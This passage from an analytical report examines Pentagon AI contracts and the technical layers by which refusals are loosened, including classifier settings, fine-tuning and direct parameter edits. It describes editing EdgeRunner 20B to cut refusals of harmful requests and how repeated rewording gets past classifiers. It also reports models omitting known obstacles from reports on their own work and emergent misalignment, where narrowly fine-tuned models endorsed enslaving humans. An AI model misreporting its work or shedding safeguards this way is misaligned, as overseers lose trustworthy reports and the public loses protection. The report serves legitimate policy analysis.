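| xAI, classified work, 2026 | Not public | None known beyond what the law forbids | Text not public | Nolan |
| Anthropic, terms in force in 2025 | Not public | Dozens of uses, including planning strikes | Breach could end service, by Michael's account | Michael, via Stone and Pirate Wires |
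| Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, May 2026 | Not public | None known beyond what the law forbids | Text not public | Nolan |
| Oracle and Reflection, May 2026 | Not public | Not public | Text not public | The Pentagon's announcements of 1 May |

### Anthropic's two limits

By the end of February 2026, the talks with Anthropic had narrowed to two limits. Anthropic wanted explicit bars on mass surveillance of Americans and on military operations that Claude carries out on its own. The Pentagon gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. If nothing else was in dispute, Anthropic had apparently stopped insisting on a general ban on planning strikes, and Michael's complaint about planning would describe the old contract, not the company's final position.

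In a later court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the Pentagon denied wanting AI for either use Anthropic feared. It said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that it did not want AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed less about these uses than about whether a vendor could write limits on them into a contract.

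Anthropic wanted its own surveillance clause because it thought the law had not caught up with AI. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* reports that the company worries about information the government can already collect legally, from social media posts to location data. A person's location, finances and search history may each reveal little, but experts cited by Fortune (2026) warn that AI can combine them into a full picture of someone's life, automatically and for very many people. A promise to obey the law does not rule out surveillance that the law permits. The Pentagon's best reply is that Congress, not a company, should close such gaps. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but it gives people no protection until Congress acts.

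Autonomous weapons also raised the question of whether the model was competent enough to be used in them. Anthropic said in its lawsuit that its restrictions were based on its "unique understanding of Claude's risks and limitations", including the model's capacity to make mistakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. A vendor does know things about its model that a customer does not, but that seems a better argument for telling the customer about the weaknesses than for keeping a contractual veto once the customer knows about them. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the quarrel over autonomy followed a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defence programme. Missile defence is a difficult case for a strict rule on autonomous weapons, because a human may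 have very little time to approve each shot.

Mistrust also played a part. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the use of its AI after the Maduro raid. Stone reports that questions about a successful operation, from an executive at a company Michael did not name, sharpened his concerns. A vendor can ask such questions to find out whether a customer is keeping to the contract, but Michael may have seen them as the first step towards cutting off service.

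The 2025 contract that The Intercept obtained doesn't resolve much of this. All four vendors' agreements mention refining models for areas such as "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later defended. But the term could cover an unarmed survey drone, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had agreed to build fully autonomous weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, adds that outsiders don't know how much of Anthropic's protection was in the contract. Some of it may have depended on a good working relationship and the company's ability to walk away.

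Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government banned its products and designated it a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

### OpenAI's conditional limits

OpenAI announced its own deal late on the night of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI says it has three red lines, two of which match Anthropic's. In the contract language it published, the Pentagon agrees not to let OpenAI's system direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

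That sentence applies only to weapons that a law or Pentagon policy requires a human to control. The contract forbids the model to direct those weapons independently. Similarly, the limit on other high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a human's approval. A source told Axios that the restrictions reflect existing law and policy, and that the parties did not intend to invent new legal standards.

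The clauses still have some value because they turn the Pentagon's own rules into contractual duties, so a breach would give OpenAI grounds to end the agreement. But OpenAI's stated red line, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, is much broader than the clause meant to enforce it.

The Pentagon can also change its own policies. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, but not for the general words "law, regulation, or Department policy". This matters in practice because NSPM-11 orders the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days.

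OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment, as well as the wording of its published clauses, to rule out fully autonomous weapons. It argues that such weapons would need a model running on the device itself. The cloud restriction probably excludes a drone that carries its own copy of ChatGPT, but it would not necessarily prevent a model in the cloud from choosing targets and passing them to other software. The published clauses do not mention target selection.

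The surveillance clause became stronger after criticism. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Legal and policy experts told Fortune that this might still allow large-scale analysis of Americans' data, and on 2 March OpenAI published an addition. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban covers personal information that the government buys commercially. OpenAI also said the department had given an assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

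The addition addresses much of Anthropic's concern about lawfully purchased data. It is hard to explain why the Pentagon could accept this wording from OpenAI but not agree similar wording with Anthropic, unless trust mattered as much as the text. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for surveillance that the government describes as incidental. The revision had not been formally signed as of 3 March, according to sources cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). In September Evans said the signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

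None of the published clauses deals with control of the filters. OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" appears in its statement, outside the contract language it quotes. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had offered no proof of its assurances, and the documents the publication later obtained provide only a little evidence. The 27 February version has a section called "System Oversight", which might cover the filters or how far OpenAI can verify what users do, but the government redacted all of it.

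If OpenAI's claim is accurate, the Pentagon accepted something close to what Michael had complained about. OpenAI runs classifiers that could block a request, and says it could end the contract after a violation. Perhaps the Pentagon minded less because the contractual limits follow its existing rules, so a user who kept to those rules would give OpenAI no reason to act. But full discretion over the filters would also let OpenAI block lawful work by mistake or on purpose. Either the Pentagon took that risk, or an unpublished part of the contract limits it.

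### Google's "should not"

According to The Information, Google's agreement requires it to help adjust its AI safety settings and filters when the government asks. No other vendor is reported to have such a duty. The agreement therefore covers how the model behaves as well as what the government may use it for.

The reported text also names the familiar red lines. The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons. The passage lists target selection under autonomous weapons and ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control". The words "not intended for" describe a purpose, and a buyer who uses the system for something else has not broken a promise. "Should not be used for" sounds more like a rule, but contracts normally impose duties with "shall" or "will", and "should" usually signals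 a recommendation. Experts cited by Nolan think the passage puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

The ending weakens the passage further because it is unclear whether "without appropriate human oversight and control" qualifies only the weapons or the surveillance as well. If it qualifies both, the passage would allow mass surveillance of Americans under appropriate human oversight and control, and the reported text does not define "appropriate". A Google spokesperson's statement to Axios has nearly the same word order and the same ambiguity. The passage is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, since it mentions target selection and does not depend on another rule requiring human control.

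The agreement also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". If Google had trained Gemini to refuse to choose targets and the Pentagon wanted it to choose them, Google could object that the parties had agreed the system should not be used this way without appropriate oversight. The Pentagon could answer that its oversight was appropriate, that the operation was lawful and that Google had no veto, and then ask Google to help change the filter.

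Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. That may be slightly too strong, because Google's reported duty is to help adjust filters, and "adjust" could mean less than "remove". Without the full clause, we can't tell whether Google could refuse a particular change, or how long it could take to make one. Bullock found no such duty in OpenAI's published terms, but warned that OpenAI had released only a small part of its contract and that other provisions might undercut its assurances.

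Some Google staff objected publicly. Close to 600 employees signed an open letter when news of the likely deal leaked. A researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, said the number later reached about a thousand. Alex Turner, a research scientist there, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and he criticised the commitment to modify filters. His post is consistent with The Information's account, though it isn't clear whether he had seen the contract. In 2018 a similar protest led Google to give up its work on Project Maven. This time management told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military.

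### Contracts nobody has published

Far less is known about the other vendors. Nolan reports that xAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to "any lawful purpose", but does not describe any limits or any duty to change filters. The main evidence about xAI's filters is still the claim by Albergotti's unnamed sources that the company had removed some model-level restrictions for the unclassified portal. Some of the firms announced in May mainly provide cloud services or hardware, and a cloud company that hosts another developer's model may be unable to change the refusals trained into it.

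The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet handed over those vendors' agreements for classified networks, which could include oversight terms. Those agreements could also show whether Google's duty to help with filters is unusual or standard, and whether other vendors received the request that OpenAI says it rejected.

All the requests described here come from the US Department of Defense. Other countries' defence ministries may want the same changes, but few could put as much pressure on an American vendor, so the terms Google and OpenAI accepted are a weak guide to what those ministries would ask for or get.

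## How are the filters changed, layer by layer?

A customer who wants fewer refusals can seek changes at several layers, from a contract clause down to the model's parameters. Shallow changes are usually easy to reverse but leave the deeper layers unchanged. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how each layer works, because vendors have not published how long their military adjustments took.

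| Change | Who can make it | How quickly | How to undo it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception to the usage policy | Vendor and customer together | Weeks or months | Amend the contract | Every technical safeguard |
| New operator instructions | The office or contractor that runs the product | Minutes, plus testing | Restore the old text | Trained refusals, classifiers, usage policy |
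| Looser classifier thresholds or disabled categories | The customer for some filters, the vendor for others | Minutes, plus testing | Restore the old setting | Trained refusals, fixed filters, usage policy |
| Further training | Whoever holds the model's parameters | Weeks or months | Go back to the earlier version | Classifiers, usage policy |
| Direct editing of the parameters | Whoever holds the parameters | Usually faster than further training | Go back to the earlier version | Classifiers, if anyone still runs them |

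### Exceptions to the usage policy

Anthropic has written contractual exceptions that let selected government agencies use its models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples include combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving advance warning of military activity. Under such an exception, an intelligence officer could ask about a foreign country's air defences without breaking Anthropic's rules, but the model would still answer or refuse as it did before.

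Anthropic decides which agencies qualify. According to its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), it considers how well the model suits the task, the agency's legal authority, safeguards against misuse and mistakes, the extent of independent and democratic oversight of the agency, and the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic. Pentagon officials who resented a vendor's questions about the Maduro raid might find the last criterion awkward.

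The published policy keeps the bans on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. It covers only models at AI Safety Level 2, a low tier in Anthropic's scheme of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. On its face, a government customer could not get an exception for a model in a higher tier.

Changing a policy can take a long time, even though it involves no engineering. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic had spent months considering how to widen its permitted uses. The plan would let defence customers use Claude to conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop, whereas they had previously used it only for tasks such as analysing cyber threats. The policy page of March 2026 still bans "malicious cyber operations". Anthropic may not count an authorised military operation as malicious,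 or the plan may never have taken effect.

### Operator instructions

Operator instructions can change what the model writes, but they do not switch off a separate classifier. In an example from Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a developer sets the filters to their strictest level, instructs Gemini to "Be as mean as possible", and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The harassment filter gives the reply a score of 0.72 for the probability of harm, and the system returns nothing. The filter sends the model no feedback, so the model does not learn to write something milder next time.

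A Pentagon office could add or delete a note about its users in the model's instructions in an afternoon. But the model can't check whether the note is true, and a member of the public could write the same note. Vendors therefore have a reason to limit how far instructions alone can loosen a model's safeguards. FitzGerald and colleagues list changes to these instructions among the known ways to get around safeguards, so an instruction that works for an honest military office may also work for a dishonest user.

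### Gemini's adjustable filters

According to Google's public documentation, customers can adjust Gemini's classifier-based filters for four categories of content: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. A reply about the weaknesses of an air-defence system would most plausibly fall under dangerous content, which Google Cloud defines as content that promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities.

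For each category, the filter gives the reply two scores between 0 and 1, one for how likely the reply is to be harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. It then labels each score negligible, low, medium or high. The developer chooses the level at which blocking starts, from low (the strictest setting) to high (the loosest that still blocks anything).

The developer can also choose which scores count. The default method uses both probability and severity, so a high score on either can trigger a block. The alternative uses probability alone. Suppose the answer about air defences gets a low probability score and a high severity score, and the developer has chosen to block only high scores. The default method would withhold the answer and the alternative would let it through, but the officer would never see which method was in use.

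There are two ways to stop the blocking altogether. With the setting called "BLOCK_NONE", every reply passes these filters but the system still returns the scores, which the operator can use to apply its own rules. With "OFF", the system neither blocks replies nor returns scores. A military office that wanted fewer interruptions but also a record of risky replies would prefer the first setting, yet that is the one Google restricts to certain users. "OFF" is the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. (The same documentation elsewhere still describes blocking at medium and above as the default, so a careful buyer would set the level explicitly.)

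These settings also apply to current models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Understand and configure safety settings*, part of the documentation for Firebase, Google's app-development platform. A developer chooses them when starting an instance of the model, and they last as long as that instance does. To reverse a change, the developer starts a new instance with the old settings.

On Google's public service, customers can't switch off the filters that block child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. The personal information filter could hinder an intelligence analyst compiling a file on a foreign official. Google may handle these filters differently in its government edition, but the public documentation doesn't cover that.

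The adjustable filters probably explain few of Gemini's refusals on military questions. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the company leaves them off by default because of "the model's inherent safety", which means that it relies mainly on what the model learned in training. In the veterans' test by FitzGerald and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 56.9% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused 54.6%, but neither returned any of the blank replies that suggest an outside filter.

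The value to the Pentagon of Google's reported duty to help adjust its filters depends on which layers the duty covers. If it covers only the public settings, the Pentagon gains very little, because ordinary customers can already turn those off. It would gain much more if the duty extended to the fixed filters or to the model's training. The reported terms don't make clear which layers Google agreed to help adjust.

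If OpenAI runs its own classifiers, as it says, a Pentagon administrator could not loosen them without the company's agreement, however simple the engineering.

### What a looser threshold costs

When a vendor loosens a classifier, it blocks fewer legitimate requests but also catches fewer violations. Suppose, using invented figures, that a military system receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 200 cross a red line and 99,800 are legitimate. At a strict threshold, the classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate requests. At a looser threshold, it catches 60% of the violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate requests.

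| Result per day | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 180 | 120 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 80 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 4,990 | 499 |
| Share of blocked requests that really cross a red line | 3.5% | 19.4% |

Loosening the threshold lets through 4,491 more legitimate requests and 60 more violations a day, or about 75 legitimate requests for each extra violation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the violations are. If each one assembles a profile of an American citizen from private data, 60 more a day could be unacceptable. If most are badly worded questions whose answers a lawyer will review anyway, staff would reasonably prefer the looser setting.

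More than 96% of the requests the strict classifier blocks are legitimate. Violations are so rare that even a small error rate on 99,800 legitimate requests produces far more blocks than a high success rate on 200 violations.

The threshold also determines how much work the human reviewers have. At five minutes per blocked request, the strict setting would require about 430 hours of review a day and the looser one about 50. A vendor with only a few cleared employees might choose the looser setting for that reason alone, since a reviewer who faces thousands of false alarms is likely to miss the real ones.

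The looser setting stops fewer persistent users than the table suggests. If a user words a forbidden request three different ways, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through, at least one would pass the strict classifier 27% of the time and the looser one 78% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures would differ, but a single-attempt catch rate is a poor guide to how well a classifier stops someone who keeps trying.

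A vendor could also keep the strict threshold and have the classifier flag requests instead of blocking them. This layer would then block none of the 4,990 legitimate requests, but it would also let through all 200 violations, and someone would have to read the flags afterwards. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, the classifiers around Anthropic's government model could both flag and block requests.

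In practice a vendor wouldn't know most of these numbers. A missed violation looks like any other request, so the vendor can only estimate how many there are by having people check a sample of the requests the classifier passed.

### Claude Gov and further training

If the refusals come from the model itself, the vendor has to change the model. Anthropic did this for Claude Gov, a set of models for US national-security customers introduced in June 2025. Anthropic says it built them using direct feedback from those customers, and that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It also claims that they understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in important languages and dialects, and interpret cybersecurity data better. A person familiar with the product said the models could operate in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic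 introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

The claim about refusals is fairly narrow. A public model might reasonably treat a document marked "secret" as a leak and decline to discuss it. That refusal makes little sense on a classified network, where such documents are ordinary. A model could stop refusing to discuss these documents and still refuse to help select targets. Anthropic's announcement does not mention fewer refusals about violence or weapons, give refusal rates, or describe the training.

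Anthropic also says that Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. But the same tests can produce different results, and a model designed to refuse less classified material should score differently on a test that counts those refusals. Without the results, outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

According to thezvi, Claude Gov kept trained refusals, ran with classifiers, and was not a "helpful only" model, meaning one that follows instructions without safety refusals. Anthropic's forward-deployed engineers could also monitor queries. If OpenAI meant Anthropic when it claimed that other labs relied mainly on usage policies, this account contradicts that claim. thezvi also wrote in March 2026 that nobody had claimed the system refused a request it should have accepted. That is weak evidence that it never wrongly refused one, because users of a classified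 system can't easily complain in public.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first to provide custom models for national-security customers. The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, so the best-documented government version of a commercial model is no longer in service there.

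Further training is harder to reverse than a threshold change because it alters many parameters at once. The vendor can go back to the previous version, but it can't easily keep the better language skills and restore only the old refusals. It also has to repeat much of the work for each new model. Training on military material alone may not reduce refusals, as happened with the original EdgeRunner 20B, so the developer may have to target them directly.

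### Cloud and on-device deployment

Where the model runs affects who can make these changes. In a cloud deployment, the customer sends text to the model and gets text back, without handling the model's parameters. A vendor that runs the service can place a classifier between the customer and the model, and the customer cannot remove it. OpenAI's promise to deploy only in the cloud keeps this arrangement in place because it rules out edge devices, meaning machines in the field such as drones or vehicle computers.

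On such a device, the customer has the parameters and all the surrounding software. A classifier would use some of the limited memory and power that the main model needs, and new versions could arrive only when the device connected to a network. Whoever controlled the device could also stop running the classifier. The vendor might use contract terms or technical locks to prevent this, but it would no longer operate the machine that enforces them.

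According to thezvi, Anthropic believes OpenAI's cloud-only promise makes little difference because this kind of work would run in the cloud anyway. That is plausible for the largest models, but less so for small models that can already run on field equipment.

Even on a classified cloud, the vendor may not be able to make changes quickly. According to DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable*, Anthropic told a court that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is on classified military networks. OpenAI has promised to update its own classifiers, so the two companies may have different arrangements. If Anthropic's description is accurate, a vendor could not remotely tighten a loosened filter, even if it learned that users were abusing the change.

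### Models that the military runs itself

A customer that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can retrain it without further consent from the developer, and can decide whether to run any classifiers. The model starts with the refusals that the developer trained into it, but the developer can't prevent the customer from changing them.

The best-documented military example is Defense Llama, which the contractor Scale AI built from Meta's Llama 3 and announced in November 2024. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, explained that the models refused some prompts about warfare planning even on secure networks with approved users. He said that an officer who is told to "seek a diplomatic solution" during an exercise will slam the laptop closed,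 and that Scale "needed to find a way to minimize those refusals".

Scale first used supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests paired with good answers. It then used human feedback, in which people show the model which responses they prefer. The feedback mainly shaped the tone, which Scale matched to the intelligence community's style guides. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies that reflect the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict. So Scale tried to replace some refusals with answers that took the law into account, but it published no test of whether this worked.

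In a demonstration, Tadross asked Defense Llama and another commercial model which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a civilian facility nearby. Defense Llama gave a long answer about factors such as the target's hardness and its distance from civilians. The other model apologised and replied that the question was outside its scope. It also refused a question about the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, which Defense Llama answered in several paragraphs. The demonstration shows that further training can remove particular refusals, but Scale chose the questions and DefenseScoop does not name the other model.

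It also does not show that the answers were useful. The Intercept (2024) reported that N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, called an answer in Scale's advertising "generic to the point of uselessness". Scale replied that the image only showed that a customised model can respond to military questions, and was not meant to represent what Defense Llama can do. That is a fair defence of the product, but outsiders still have no real answer to judge.

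Meta supported Defense Llama, and on the day Scale announced it, Meta said it was making Llama available to US agencies for defence and national-security work. But a developer's approval matters less once the parameters are public, because anyone who already has a copy can ignore the licence terms. DefenseScoop noted reports that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had also adapted Llama for possible military use.

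Meta did not need to run a classifier or approve each change to Defense Llama, but the Pentagon still depended on a contractor, Scale, which had decided what the model should answer. Users could reach the model only through Scale's platform, Donovan, inside controlled government environments.

A customer who has the model's parameters can also edit them directly to weaken its tendency to refuse, without teaching it anything new. FitzGerald and colleagues made the altered version of EdgeRunner 20B this way. The edit raised the answer rate on the veterans' questions by 66.5 percentage points, but the model still refused 29.0% of them. Its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2% in relative terms. Direct editing is less selective than Scale's training, because it is likely to weaken justified refusals as well as false ones.

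### What Nvidia and Reflection supplied

The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 brought in two suppliers of open-weight models, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI. Emil Michael said the reason was diversity of supply, telling CNBC it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", as Breaking Defense reported. He did not mention refusals, but a military that can run its own copy of a model does not have to negotiate with the developer over each filter.

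The public record does not show exactly what the two companies delivered. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them among eight suppliers "for lawful operational use", but does not name models or describe safeguards. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, its family of open models for agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes an arrangement with Palantir that gives some idea of how such a model could work on an air-gapped network. Government agencies can run customised Nemotron models on their own infrastructure, train them on their own data and keep full ownership of the resulting parameters. They can keep improving the models with feedback from use, and they control the data, the models and the means of auditing them. Most of the examples are civilian, such as food safety and highways,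 and it isn't clear whether the arrangement is connected to the Pentagon agreement.

FitzGerald and colleagues found that Nemotron Nano 9B refused 55.1% of the veterans' questions and the larger Nano 30B refused 66.8%. Nano 30B also returned blank replies to 4.2% of the questions when it ran on Amazon's hosting service. A military office that ran its own copy would probably not get the blank replies, but it would still get the refusals until someone retrained or edited the model.

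Reflection's case is stranger because it had no public model to supply when the Pentagon announced their agreement. Three weeks later, the company still had not released a frontier open-weight model, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). It released the weights of its first, Beam, on 16 October, according to Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026). Neither Reflection nor the Pentagon has said whether the company supplied a private model before then or the agreement covered only a future one.

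Some models that customers run themselves, including Beam, are too large for a field device. Beam has 501 billion parameters, although it uses only 23 billion of them for any given token (a short piece of text). At one byte per parameter, it would need about 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than a typical laptop has. The Pentagon would probably run it in a data centre, as it would a vendor's model, but the Pentagon would control what ran alongside it.

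Reflection trained safety behaviour into the parameters of its model, Beam. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), the company trained a separate safety model from the same starting point, then combined the two by training one model to imitate both. It planned to publish Beam under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify a model and use it for any purpose. Reflection also planned to release its internal safety tests. A military customer could run those tests before and after adjusting the model to see which refusals had disappeared, but the licence would not require it to run them or share the results.

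## What happens to a model's behaviour when it refuses less?

There seems to be no public evaluation of an adjusted model in military service. The developers of Claude Gov and Defense Llama published no such tests, and no results have appeared for the models now running on the classified networks. All the evidence below is therefore indirect and comes from one military model that researchers altered, models trained on unrelated material, cyber tests and simulated crises.

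Loosening a model's filters can have three effects. An officer who asks about an enemy's air defences may get an answer, which is what the Pentagon wants. Someone on the same network who asks for a file on an American's private life may also get one, which is harmful compliance. The model may also start doing things nobody asked for, such as attacking a computer its orders don't cover during a long task. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish the first effect from the second, and it doesn't measure the third.

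### More answers, at a cost in accuracy

The best data on legitimate answers come from EdgeRunner 20B, the military model that FitzGerald and colleagues edited to refuse less. The team made many versions, some with lighter or heavier edits than the one that gained 66.5 points on the veterans' questions, and the table shows a selection. Its last three columns give the relative change from the original model's scores, so −2% would turn a score of 80% into 78.4%. The military column averages ten tests.

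| Veterans' questions answered | Harmful non-military requests refused | Military tests | General tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 95% | −0.3% | +0.1% | +1.0% |
| 50.2% | 72% | −1.1% | −1.5% | −10.7% |
| 69.5% | 57% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| 79.6% | 49% | −4.8% | −3.0% | −13.9% |
| 88.2% | 40% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% |
| 93.1% | 10% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |
| 82.7% | 4% | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% |

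Getting the model to answer up to about half the questions barely lowers its performance on the military tests, but beyond that the loss grows quickly. Raising the answer rate from 88.2% to 93.1% doubles the loss, and the heaviest edit produces a model that answers fewer questions and gets far more wrong. A customer who writes "minimal refusal rates" into a contract without specifying a number is asking for the edits in this table with the largest losses.

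The effect on scores varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. In the version that answered 79.6% of the questions, scores on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16.2%, while scores on one of the combat-medicine tests barely changed. An office that checked its adjusted model only on medical questions would have missed the drop. The team read cases where the original model had been right and a heavily edited one was wrong, and found no clear pattern. The edited model reasoned at the same length as the original but reached the wrong answer more often, so a user would see no warning sign.

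Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions about health, law, politics and other subjects, fell much more than the general average. Refusing a request and rejecting a false belief may rely on some of the same mechanisms inside the model, but this is a guess, and the team did not investigate it.

These results concern one fairly small model and one way of editing it. The team also tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that somebody had edited with the same software. Its general scores were 12.3% below the original's, so the modest drop at 69.5% may not be typical. A vendor with a large budget could probably do better through further training, but FitzGerald and colleagues did not build the purpose-made military model they recommend, so no comparison is possible.

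### Harmful requests

The second column of the table is the only direct measurement here of harmful compliance in a military model. After the lightest edit, the model refused 95% of a set of harmful requests unrelated to the armed forces. The version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions refused 57% of those requests, and the version that answered 93.1% refused 10%. Some drop was inevitable, because the software searches for edits that reduce refusals on exactly this set. Still, with a method this blunt, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply as the model answered more of the veterans' questions.

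FitzGerald and colleagues write that many safety behaviours "can and should be preserved in military models", and that developers should remove only those that stop soldiers from doing their jobs. They give examples of behaviours that safety teams work on, such as revealing personal information and impersonating people, but they did not test which safeguards against these survived their edits.

More selective methods may exist. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so that the company can make it refuse more for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The same model can therefore refuse more for some users than for others. If the technique can also make a model refuse less, a vendor could let cleared analysts ask about air defences without changing what the public gets, but OpenAI describes using it only to make the model stricter.

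OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, after finding that they resisted jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards) less well than before. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's system card, which reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on their work. The card does not connect these omissions to the refusal boundaries, but the result shows why a vendor should rerun all its tests after an adjustment, including those that seem unrelated.

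Even a perfect civilian test would not single out requests that are still wrong when a cleared soldier makes them, such as a request to draft a false report about a dead detainee. Nobody has published a test made up of such requests.

### Why refusals do not catch wrong answers

A safety refusal depends on the subject of a request and the harm the answer could do, and very little on whether the model knows the facts. A model that refuses more is therefore not necessarily more careful about accuracy. It can refuse a question about radar that it would have answered correctly, then confidently give the wrong range for a missile because the question looked harmless.

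In the law-of-war exam by Johns and colleagues, the 20 models with published scores averaged about 92%. They failed roughly 8% of the questions, while all the models together refused only 0.3%, so wrong answers outnumbered refusals by about 25 to 1. Mistral 7B never refused and had the lowest accuracy, 81.1%. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often and scored only slightly better, at 82.4%. Even the strong models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning in operations, where an officer might especially want reliable advice.

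Refusals prevent some errors by accident, because the model would have answered some of the refused questions wrongly. Removing refusals therefore produces more wrong answers as well as more good ones. As an example with invented figures, suppose a military staff asks 1,000 questions. The standard model refuses 600 and gets 5% of the other 400 wrong. The adjusted model answers everything, makes the same errors on the 400, and gets 15% of the previously refused 600 wrong because its training covered those subjects poorly.

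| | Standard model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 380 | 890 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 110 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 5% | 11% |

Most staffs would choose the adjusted model, but they would need to check its answers more carefully than before, and the questions it used to refuse are often those where a mistake would do the most harm. The real figures could be better or worse, because the veterans' test records whether a model answered but doesn't grade the answer.

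A model that always answers may also fail to indicate when it lacks the information to answer. FitzGerald and colleagues used an OpenAI model to build a synthetic question set that contains invented terms and many questions that nobody could answer. The best response to those is that information is missing. Some public models gave this response fairly often, including Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning (12.4% of the set) and Llama 4 Scout (12.1%). The original EdgeRunner 20B refused 95.3% of the set on safety grounds and almost never responded that it lacked information. The edited version answered 76.0%, and the share of questions on which it responded that it lacked information rounded to zero.

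After the edit, the model refused less but did not say "I don't know" instead. FitzGerald and colleagues do not say how many of the 1,047 questions are unanswerable, so we can't work out how many of the new answers were made up. Some must have been, unless all the questions it newly answered were answerable.

The way a customer measures refusals could make this worse. If a contractor searches replies for phrases like "I can't" and rewards a model for avoiding them, honest admissions of ignorance will count against the model. FitzGerald and colleagues avoid this problem by putting such admissions in a separate category. The publicly known text of the clause the Pentagon proposed to OpenAI does not distinguish them from refusals.

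### Can training on military answers change unrelated behaviour?

Most vendors would weaken refusals by retraining the model rather than editing a few parameters, and training on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave hostile or deceptive answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

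Training on bad code can change what a model says about humanity, so a military office might reasonably worry that training on how to destroy a bridge might do something similar. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from bad medical advice, so it isn't limited to programming.

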